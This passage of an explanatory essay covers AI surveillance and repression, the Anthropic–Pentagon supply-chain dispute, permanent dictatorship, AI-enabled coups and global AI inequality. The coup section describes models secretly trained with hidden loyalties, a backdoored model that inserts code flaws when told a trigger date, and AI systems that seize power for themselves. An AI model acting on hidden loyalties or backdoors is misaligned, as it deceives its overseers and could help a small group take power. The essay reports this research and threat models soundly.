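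The pattern could still have another cause, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money to spend on technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather as a kind of natural experiment. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one prefecture join in, but it shouldn't otherwise affect what the local police buy. The researchers used an algorithm to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. Unrest predicted this way was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather on its own did not predict purchases, which makes it less likely that storms influenced police spending in some other way.

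The harder question was whether the technology worked. Comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a weaker effect where the police already had more facial recognition. Their main estimate, leaving out the smaller terms and the controls, is:

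unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × police AI)

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with police AI one standard deviation above average, the same increase raised unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less. When police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

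This is good evidence, though less certain than the headline figure suggests. The estimate of −0.23 is statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four main versions of the analysis and narrowly misses that threshold in the other two. Police choose how much AI to buy, unlike the weather, so a prefecture with a lot of facial recognition might also have better informants or harsher judges. Beraja and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies had no detectable effect on unrest, and neither the amount of past unrest nor local leaders' prospects of promotion explained the result. Accounting for police hiring barely changed it. But they could not check every other method of repression, and news reports may miss protests that censors hid.

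Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the idea that AI replaces some of the labour that repression requires. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Repression as a customer

The same contracts also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49% increase. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. This is probably partly because police contracts give companies access to huge amounts of data, which they can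 reuse to improve other products.

Companies that won police contracts were not increasing their output unusually fast beforehand, which makes it less likely that the contracts simply went to better companies. Afterward, they produced more than companies that won contracts from other government agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The split between government and commercial software is less reliable, because the program that classified products by customer had a median accuracy of only 72%.

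Companies with these police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where very few companies export. If police spending keeps improving the technology and the technology keeps suppressing unrest, each could sustain the other for a long time.

In a later study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, followed the technology abroad. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Their figures for the average importing country show who buys from whom:

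| Surveillance AI deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, but autocracies and weak democracies buy more than their imports of other advanced technology would predict. They also tend to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their imports of other advanced technology from China don't rise in those years, and strong democracies don't buy more surveillance AI from China during unrest. Some governments therefore probably want the technology for political control.

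The deals are weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. They include the German company Bosch's security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, which is unlikely to help anyone arrest dissidents. Democratic institutions tended to weaken when autocracies and weak democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but the imports may not have caused the decline, because a frightened government may buy cameras and weaken its courts at the same time. China accounts for only about 15% of the deals, and a government that lost access to Chinese suppliers would have others to choose from.

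### What language models have added

The data in both studies end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show what language models have changed. Most of the later evidence comes from leaks and from developers' reports on accounts they have banned.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help debug a social media monitoring tool. The users described the tool as looking for posts about protests in Western countries over human rights in China and sending reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI thought the tool itself probably ran on a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. If so, banning the accounts would not have stopped it from working.

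An OpenAI report in October 2025 described a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs. The planned system would have compared travel bookings with police records to warn officials when people they considered high-risk were traveling. The proposal doesn't prove that anyone built the system, but it suggests that officials or their contractors wanted it.

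In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database that is closer to evidence of actual use. It contained 133,000 examples of writing, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, for a language model to sort by political sensitivity. Nobody has established who built the database or whether censors relied on it.

Developers' reports are reasonable evidence that people connected to governments have tried to use language models for surveillance. The reports can't show how common this is, because developers see only what happens on their own services and choose what to publish. No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has yet measured whether language models reduce protest or make censorship more effective.

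### Can AI explain the decline in freedom?

Political freedom began declining before governments had AI surveillance tools. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, has recorded a worldwide decline every year since 2006. Facial recognition became accurate enough for large-scale police use only in the following decade. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies.

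Freedom House also found that internet freedom fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it examined and improved in 17. These ratings can't isolate AI's effect because they cover arrests, blocked websites and pressure on the media, much of which requires no AI. They do suggest that the demand for repression was already growing when companies began to offer better tools for it.

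### The same tools in democracies

Elected governments also buy surveillance technology. Sania and colleagues examined six AI systems in democracies and autocracies, looking for features that help officials coerce people or avoid accountability.

| System | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Record vehicle number plates | Police often give vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little |
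| Facial-recognition vans, Britain | Find suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion and no specific law governs the vans |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detect possible welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged more applicants with non-Western nationalities |
| Lavender, Gaza | Recommend people as targets to the Israeli military | Analysts reportedly took about 20 seconds to check a target, despite a 10% error rate |
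| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Identify people for police to investigate or detain | Simple and arbitrary rules decide whom police detain |
| Sfera, Moscow | Let metro passengers pay by face | Police used it to detain people who had joined protests |

Sania and colleagues expected the troubling features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both. For example, several systems combine records that people gave to the government for other purposes, and human reviewers often fail to check the results properly.

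This doesn't mean that the systems are equally dangerous. Sania and colleagues chose well-documented systems and left it to future research to study which features might prevent abuse. Amsterdam's is the only system they confirm was dismantled, which officials did after audits found bias. Lavender was used in a war, so it is also a poor guide to how governments treat their own citizens.

Moscow is the clearest example of AI changing what police could do. The city introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and some past protesters reported being arrested shortly before public holidays, before any protest had begun. Russian police detained protesters long before they had facial recognition, but without it they would have found it far harder to pick out particular people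 among millions of passengers.

AI probably explains less of the repression in Xinjiang than is commonly believed. Advanced cameras and software gather information, but investigations cited by Sania and colleagues found that simple rules, not machine learning, determined who was detained. The Chinese government could have ordered mass detentions without AI, but automated data collection gave officials a long list of people to apply those rules to.

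None of the six systems needs a frontier model, so a treaty that limited only the largest training runs would not have affected them. Preventing this kind of repression depends more on courts, privacy laws and limits on what police may buy.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the United States, the sharpest dispute over such limits has been about a contract. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In January 2026, it asked to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude could not yet be used safely for either, according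 to the judge's ruling, reposted as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

The department denied that it wanted to do these things. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government objected to a private company controlling how the military uses the company's technology.

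If mass surveillance were clearly illegal, a contract that prohibited it would have placed few further limits on the department. But the law may allow more than Parnell implied, as Amodei's example of recording conversations in public places suggests, and a promise to use AI lawfully does not protect people from surveillance that the law allows.

On 27 February, Trump and War Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth issued a formal decision on 3 March. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict.

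In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She decided that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also called the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim".

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority decided that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intentions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also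 rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this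 ruling too, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

The dispute is evidence that a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard. Anthropic says the government's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies may decide that a similar restriction isn't worth the risk. The government could also turn to a competitor with fewer restrictions or use a model that anyone can download. The dispute is not evidence that the US government has used AI for mass surveillance.

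### Myths, failures and uses against repression

Some of the most famous examples of AI repression are partly mythical. China has no single national score for its citizens, though many Western accounts describe its social credit system as an AI that scores everyone. Even Sania and colleagues list the system among AI systems for mass surveillance and call it a form of "behavioral scoring". Most of it consists of regulatory records on companies and various blacklists, including a court list that bars people who have failed to pay their debts from buying plane tickets. Some cities have tried giving residents points, often with officials recording good and bad behaviour by hand. The blacklists can be harsh, but a clerk could maintain them with an ordinary database, without AI.

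Surveillance can also fail to prevent a protest when enough people are angry. In November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily monitored Chinese cities demonstrated against strict Covid-19 rules, and some called for Xi to resign. The government abandoned most of the rules within weeks. Police later tracked down some of the protesters, so surveillance still made protesting more dangerous.

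AI can help citizens, too. In a 2024 study by researchers at Google DeepMind, a language model was given the opinions of people who disagreed about a political question and drafted a statement that the group might support. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A city council could use such a tool to find a compromise on housing or traffic, but it would be much less useful to people whose government has no interest in their opinions.

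Journalists in Venezuela have used AI to keep reporting under a repressive government. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, the authorities arrested reporters, and a group of news organisations began using AI-generated presenters to read the news. This meant journalists didn't have to appear on screen, but those who gathered the stories still risked arrest.

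## Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

Dictators depend on other people to guard the palace, collect taxes and succeed them when they die, and any of these people may prove disloyal. AI far more capable than today's surveillance tools might do these jobs without ever changing sides. This could lead to lock-in, where one group's power or values become extremely hard to change for a very long time.

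In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Such a government would try to control nearly every part of people's lives. Caplan, who also posted the estimate on Econlib (2008), admitted that it involved guesswork, so it is better evidence of his concern than of the actual risk.

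### What has ended dictatorships

Many regimes change course after their founder dies. Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later. A few years after Mao's death in 1976, China was letting farmers sell part of their crops for profit. Caplan calls succession "the key to longevity" on Econlib (2005). In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, he argues that revolutions bring ruthless true believers to power, and that prospects are bleak until that generation dies. With advanced AI, a regime could train a model on the founder's decisions and give it authority over his successors. Faster medical research might also keep him alive longer.

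Longer lives alone would probably not keep dictators in power much longer. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. Presumably, most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age would end their rule.

Dictatorships often fall because soldiers or officials stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and three days later a firing squad shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a dictator with a loyal automated army and police force would no longer need supporters who could abandon him. If AI also ran the ministries, no official could quietly delay an order.

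A large enough crowd can overwhelm the police. Egyptian protesters did so within four days in January 2011, and the president resigned two weeks later, after the army declined to fire on the protesters. AI surveillance could stop many such crowds from forming, and a government with enough armed drones could defeat the rest.

Citizens also have power because the government needs their work. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's oil exports, and the shah fled in January. If machines pumped the oil and ran the power plants, a government could ignore a strike indefinitely.

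Foreign pressure is harder for a ruler to escape. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. A regime can also weaken when its members see that people abroad live better. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. AI could protect a regime from its rivals if it gave the regime an overwhelming military lead, and it could help censors hide how people live abroad.

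No government can yet replace its army and workforce with machines. Finnveden and colleagues assume a strong form of AGI, which can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. If AI or robots fall short of that, a ruler will still need some people, who will have some power over him.

### From decades to centuries

Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of falling can greatly change how long it lasts. If the risk each year is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of years that the regime has even odds of lasting:

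n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Yearly chance of falling | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 34 years | 13% |
| 0.3% | About 231 years | 74% |
| 0.1% | About 693 years | 90% |
| 0.00007% | About a million years | Over 99.9% |

These risks are illustrative and don't describe any real government, but they show why a regime would have to deal with every threat to become nearly permanent. Suppose a regime has a 2% risk of falling each year, with foreign pressure accounting for 0.3 percentage points. If AI removed every domestic threat, the regime's median lifespan would rise from 34 years to about 231. To reach 693 years, the regime would also have to remove two-thirds of the risk from abroad.

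The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. In real regimes, the risk jumps when a ruler dies or loses a war, and an economic crisis can raise it for several years in a row.

Regimes also differ in how likely they are to collapse. If half of a group of regimes had a 2% chance of collapsing each year and the other half had a 0.1% chance, about 87% of those that survived a century would come from the more stable half. Long survival is therefore some evidence that a regime is strong. That evidence could mislead if the regime relies on AI, because an automated army might have a flaw that nobody discovers for decades and that then disables every drone at once.

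### How to preserve a ruler's wishes

The argument that lock-in could last millions of years rests on digital copying. Finnveden and colleagues begin with how to preserve a ruler's values. A written constitution can't answer every new question, but an AI could store an enormous amount of detail about what a regime's founders wanted and apply it to cases they never considered.

The stored data would slowly pick up errors, but the regime could correct them by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the regime would keep copies in different places in case an earthquake or a bomb destroyed a whole data centre.

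Preserving the data doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep acting on it. An AI that learns from experience might gradually change its goals, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that whenever an important decision came up, the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and let it decide. Several copies could learn about the situation in different ways and then vote. A very cautious regime might ban philosophy or halt technological progress to keep its AI from encountering questions that could change its goals.

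The last requirement is to stop anyone from destroying the institution. If the institution already had uncontested military and economic power, it could watch everyone closely enough to prevent them from building powerful weapons or a rival state. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution set up and armed by most of the world's powers could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

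They consider the storage and defence parts of this argument solid, but are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep them fixed. They also argue only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone will do it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* goes further, saying that institutions enforced by AGI are fairly likely to be created within our lifetimes. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is more doubtful. It points out that a regime trying to lock itself in would face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

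### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always required many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. AI could change this in three ways.

1. **Loyal replacements.** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. When he cancels an election, nobody in the chain of command refuses to help.
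2. **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve him. The model behaves normally in tests, and the army buys it. If the company also uses the model to build its successors, the model could pass on the same loyalty.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials control AI that is far more capable than anyone else's. They put millions of copies to work on hacking, propaganda and weapons design before outsiders know that the system exists.

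Some experimental evidence supports the worry about hidden loyalties. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But inserting a flaw in response to a date is much simpler than secretly serving one person for years, and nobody has shown that a model could keep up such a loyalty without being caught.

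Exclusive access seems easier to arrange, since companies already use new models internally before releasing them. The danger depends on the size of the lead. A company whose best model is two months ahead of its competitors' probably couldn't use it to overthrow a government, but a sudden speedup in AI research could make the lead much larger.

### Losing power without a coup

Citizens could also lose their influence gradually, through decisions that each seem reasonable. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a path that begins when governments that want growth and fear falling behind other countries exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries. They then become partners of the security services, and can punish a country or competitor by cutting off its access to AI.

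In Carvalho's scenario, the rich and powerful also stop needing everyone else. Throughout history they have depended on workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to accept public education and other reforms. Once machines did the work, the rich and powerful would no longer have that reason, and might not support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. People might also put less effort into learning skills that AI had made worthless, which would make them even easier to replace.

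Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. His argument that companies will concentrate the economy depends on frontier AI remaining expensive and hard to copy, but citizens could lose their leverage even if it became cheap and easy to copy. He may underestimate the power of the vote. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. People who lost their economic value would be in much more danger if they also lost fair elections.

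Elections depend on courts, universities and a free press. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to weaken all three, even if nobody intends it, by eroding expertise, taking decisions away from people who should think them through, and isolating people from one another. For example, a welfare office might let AI decide claims and stop training new caseworkers. If a later government used the AI to deny benefits to opposition supporters, few employees would understand the system well enough to notice, and even fewer would have the authority to object.

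Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", a much stronger claim than their evidence supports. They argue mainly from theories of how institutions work. A court that uses AI to search old cases may still be able to rule against a president, and the danger is greater where AI replaces the people who might have refused an order.

The economist Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes a speculative scenario in which the American government fails to adapt to AI and private powers take over as it weakens. Lawsuits written by AI swamp the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitration. Tax audits collapse, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones and facial-recognition cameras. In the 2040s many cities become company towns, with checkpoints that log every passenger's identity.

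The future Hammond describes does not much resemble a single permanent dictatorship. People could in principle leave one private city for another, and he calls the situation unstable. But residents would have fewer rights against a company than against a government, and a fragmented country might be easier for a well-armed group to conquer. In his scenario, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

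### A government with no rivals

Caplan regards movement towards world government as the great political danger, because a totalitarian world government would have no foreign competitors or foreign ideas to contend with. A totalitarian state that competes with freer countries has to let some of its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall behind. That contact may make the next generation less committed to the system. Caplan's 5% estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if only one is left.

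The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government also could not "vote with their feet". In the earlier example, ending foreign pressure would remove the last 0.3 percentage points of yearly risk to the regime, and the formula would then set no limit on how long it could last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways a world government could emerge. The major powers might agree to form one to manage very rapid technological change, or one country might outgrow all the others. Suppose AI makes growth accelerate, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one country is one unit of time ahead of its rival. It will be about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival is at t = 1, and almost 150 times as large when the rival is at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never change. Nobody knows whether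 AI will produce growth of this kind, but if it did, a country with a modest lead could come to dominate the world without a war.

Some international bodies carry a greater risk of tyranny than others. An agency that checks national regulators has no army, and its members could stop cooperating with it. The risk is greater for a body that controls the only advanced AI in the world, as a joint project with a legal monopoly might.

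Refusing to create such a body is also risky, because a country that won an unregulated race could become a world government anyway. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be good. For example, a lasting guarantee of basic rights could prevent a future dictator from locking in something worse. They suggest leaving such an institution open to change through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes.

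### Where the argument could fail

A dictator might not be able to control his AI. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, since few people would be left to check on it. AI systems with aims of their own could then take power for themselves. This risk gives a would-be dictator good reason to hesitate, but people would be no freer if AI systems ruled instead.

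Even perfectly obedient AI would leave open the question of whom it should obey. If only the ruler could change its instructions, his sudden death might leave everyone bound by orders that no one could correct. If a committee could change them, its members might fight over access to the AI, as rivals have long fought over succession. An enemy could also hack the system. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of its weapons, which would be far worse for a ruler than a mutiny by one regiment.

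Technology has often changed what people believe and who has power. The printing press helped spread Protestantism, an effect that rulers opposed to Protestantism could not foresee. A future regime might ban research, but if it had foreign rivals it would fall behind, as Caplan argues. A regime without rivals could stagnate without falling behind. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation willing to give up growth and new technology could remain stable on Earth for millions of years.

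Every past dictatorship relied on people, so the collapse of so many is weak evidence about whether an automated one would collapse. No one has observed an automated regime surviving a crisis either, and the claim that one could last for millions of years rests on reasoning about machines that nobody has built. If AGI arrives and rulers can control it, dictatorships that last much longer than today's seem quite plausible. A permanent one requires much more to go right for the ruler, including the defeat or absence of every serious rival.

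### Preventing a seizure of power

Most of the proposed safeguards would keep any one group from controlling all of the most capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and access to frontier AI to stay open to many parties. Carvalho favours strong competition policy, which could stop AI companies from buying up other industries. Wider access may also help criminals, so developers would still need to restrict the most dangerous abilities and check who was using them.

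Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each route to a coup. Developers would write rules that forbid their models from helping anyone seize power illegally, and several independent teams would test whether the models followed them. Auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties, and tight security would make it harder for an employee to tamper with training. Companies would tell outsiders how they are using their computing power and what their most capable models can do. They would also share those models with several independent groups, so that a legislature or watchdog could use AI as capable as the president's.

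Some of these measures have to come early. A government might agree to share power while it is unsure who will lead in AI, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that the world can't leave this problem for a future superintelligence to solve.

Rules for military AI may matter most, since an army that refuses illegal orders can stop a coup, whether its soldiers are people or machines. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a supplier can't easily insist on such refusals by itself, so legislatures would probably have to require them.

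## Would global rules reduce inequality or fix it in place?

A lead in AI could last a very long time even if no dictator defended it. If governments agreed to limit frontier training, the countries with the best models and most of the chips would keep them, and other countries would have accepted rules that stop them from catching up. Without limits, though, the leaders may pull further ahead.

AI could increase inequality within countries as well as between them. The owners of AI companies may grow rich while other people in the same country lose their jobs. Governments also differ in how much say they have over the rules. Reducing one of these inequalities can leave the others unchanged. For example, an equal vote for the Philippines in a new AI agency would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who had been replaced by a chatbot.

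### How wide is the gap?

AI tools gained 1.2 billion users in three years, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a UN Development Programme (UNDP) study that concentrates on Asia and the Pacific. Nearly 70% of those users are in developing countries, but so are more than four-fifths of the world's people. In some rich countries two in three people use AI, while in many low-income countries only about 5% do. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that such unequal starting points could widen the gaps between countries after a long period of narrowing.

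The means of building AI are even more concentrated. Researchers at Oxford University found AI-focused data centres in only 32 countries in 2025. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported the same year that 100 companies, mainly American and Chinese, did 40% of the world's corporate research and development.

Existing models also perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a UN News Service report on a brief that the UN's scientific panel published in November. Many governments would struggle to discover this themselves. In poorer countries, more than half of the public agencies surveyed for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) had no way to evaluate how well their AI performed.

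Poor countries may lose fewer jobs, however. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. The foreword to the full study gives less than a tenth and more than a third, perhaps because it includes other kinds of AI, but the ratio is similar. The gap is partly due to poverty, which leaves more people in manual work, such as farming, that a chatbot can't do. The jobs most at risk include call-centre work and entry-level software jobs, which have been a way into the middle class.

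The World Bank thinks poor countries can gain a lot without building frontier models. In Ghana, Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gave pupils nearly a year's worth of extra learning for as little as $5 each. But even cheap tools need electricity and a signal, and nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable power. More than two-thirds lack dependable internet access.

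### Who writes the rules?

ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, and that the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. UNCTAD found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of the main AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

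In the consultation before July's Global Dialogue in Geneva, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that these countries would write different rules. Participants chose to take part, so the result doesn't measure world opinion. The ranking also doesn't show how much safety a government would give up for a data centre.

The two aims overlap more than the ranking implies. A health ministry that can test a diagnostic model in its own language gains both capacity and safety. The Dialogue's co-chairs seem to have meant something similar when they concluded, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that countries need "capacity, not access alone".

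African policy shows the same priorities. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 official speeches and statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's also put a high emphasis on safety, and six put a low emphasis on it. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the common view among officials when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." When officials did discuss risks, they mostly mentioned disinformation, privacy and lost jobs, and said little about the concentration of power or losing control of advanced systems.

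One explanation is that a government without enough hospitals has more urgent priorities than studying superintelligence. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the answer, because AI-generated disinformation has already reached African elections and dependence on foreign technology is growing. They based their ratings on their own reading of a small set of documents. The ratings also measure what governments say in public, which may differ from what officials worry about or can afford to do.

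Even when poorer countries join global AI bodies, they may have to serve alongside the companies they want to regulate. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members in July. It includes leaders from countries such as Rwanda, Namibia and Togo, as well as the heads of Nvidia and Amazon.

### Would a limit freeze the ranking?

The MIRI draft treaty shows how an equal rule can have unequal effects. DeepSeek could keep selling access to DeepSeek-V3, which is already over the draft's training limit, but a Brazilian company that trained a rival of the same size would break the law.

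The draft would hardly affect the kind of work the World Bank recommends, which is adapting existing tools. Suppose a university in Accra wants to teach a model with 8 billion parameters to answer farmers' questions in Twi, a language that millions of Ghanaians speak. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. A billion tokens of text would therefore take:

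6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 1/200 of the level at which the draft would require approval. One H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish in 33 hours. The university would probably find it harder to get a billion tokens of good Twi text than to get the chip.

How much poor countries would lose under a frontier limit depends on how AI develops. If the main benefits come from cheap tutors and crop forecasts, a country can do well without training a frontier model. If AI eventually does most of the world's paid work, the owners of the best systems could collect much of the world's income, and a promise never to build one would be very expensive. Even then, an unregulated race would probably be worse for most poor countries, because almost none of them could win it.

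A limit on chip sales is harder to defend as fair than a limit on training. A training limit at least stops the leaders from moving further ahead, but American export controls restrict other countries while American companies keep developing AI.

### What the nuclear bargain promised

Governments have traded access to technology for restraint before. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and other members promised to help them obtain it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

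Many developing countries think they got less than they were promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, the main exporters formed a group to restrict nuclear sales. Its rules also limited what treaty members could buy. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. The nuclear powers promised more than half a century ago to negotiate disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads.

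The nuclear powers reply that the world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and that the IAEA has helped poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. They also point out that some countries broke their side of the bargain. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and North Korea used a supposedly civilian reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

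Both sides can make these arguments because the treaty never specified how much technology counts as enough. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by requiring a definite amount of computing time by a set date, with a penalty for failing to provide it.

A harder problem is that most countries have little to bargain with if all they can offer is restraint. Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons research programme to give up before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but few countries today could train a frontier model even if they tried. They can offer help with enforcement instead. Countries that host data centres or handle chip shipments could let inspectors in and report suspicious resales, and the leading powers would need that help to enforce a limit.

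Some of the newer proposals make access depend on following rules, without giving poorer countries much influence. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and give the technology to those who follow them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that sellers' access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed.

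### Sharing chips

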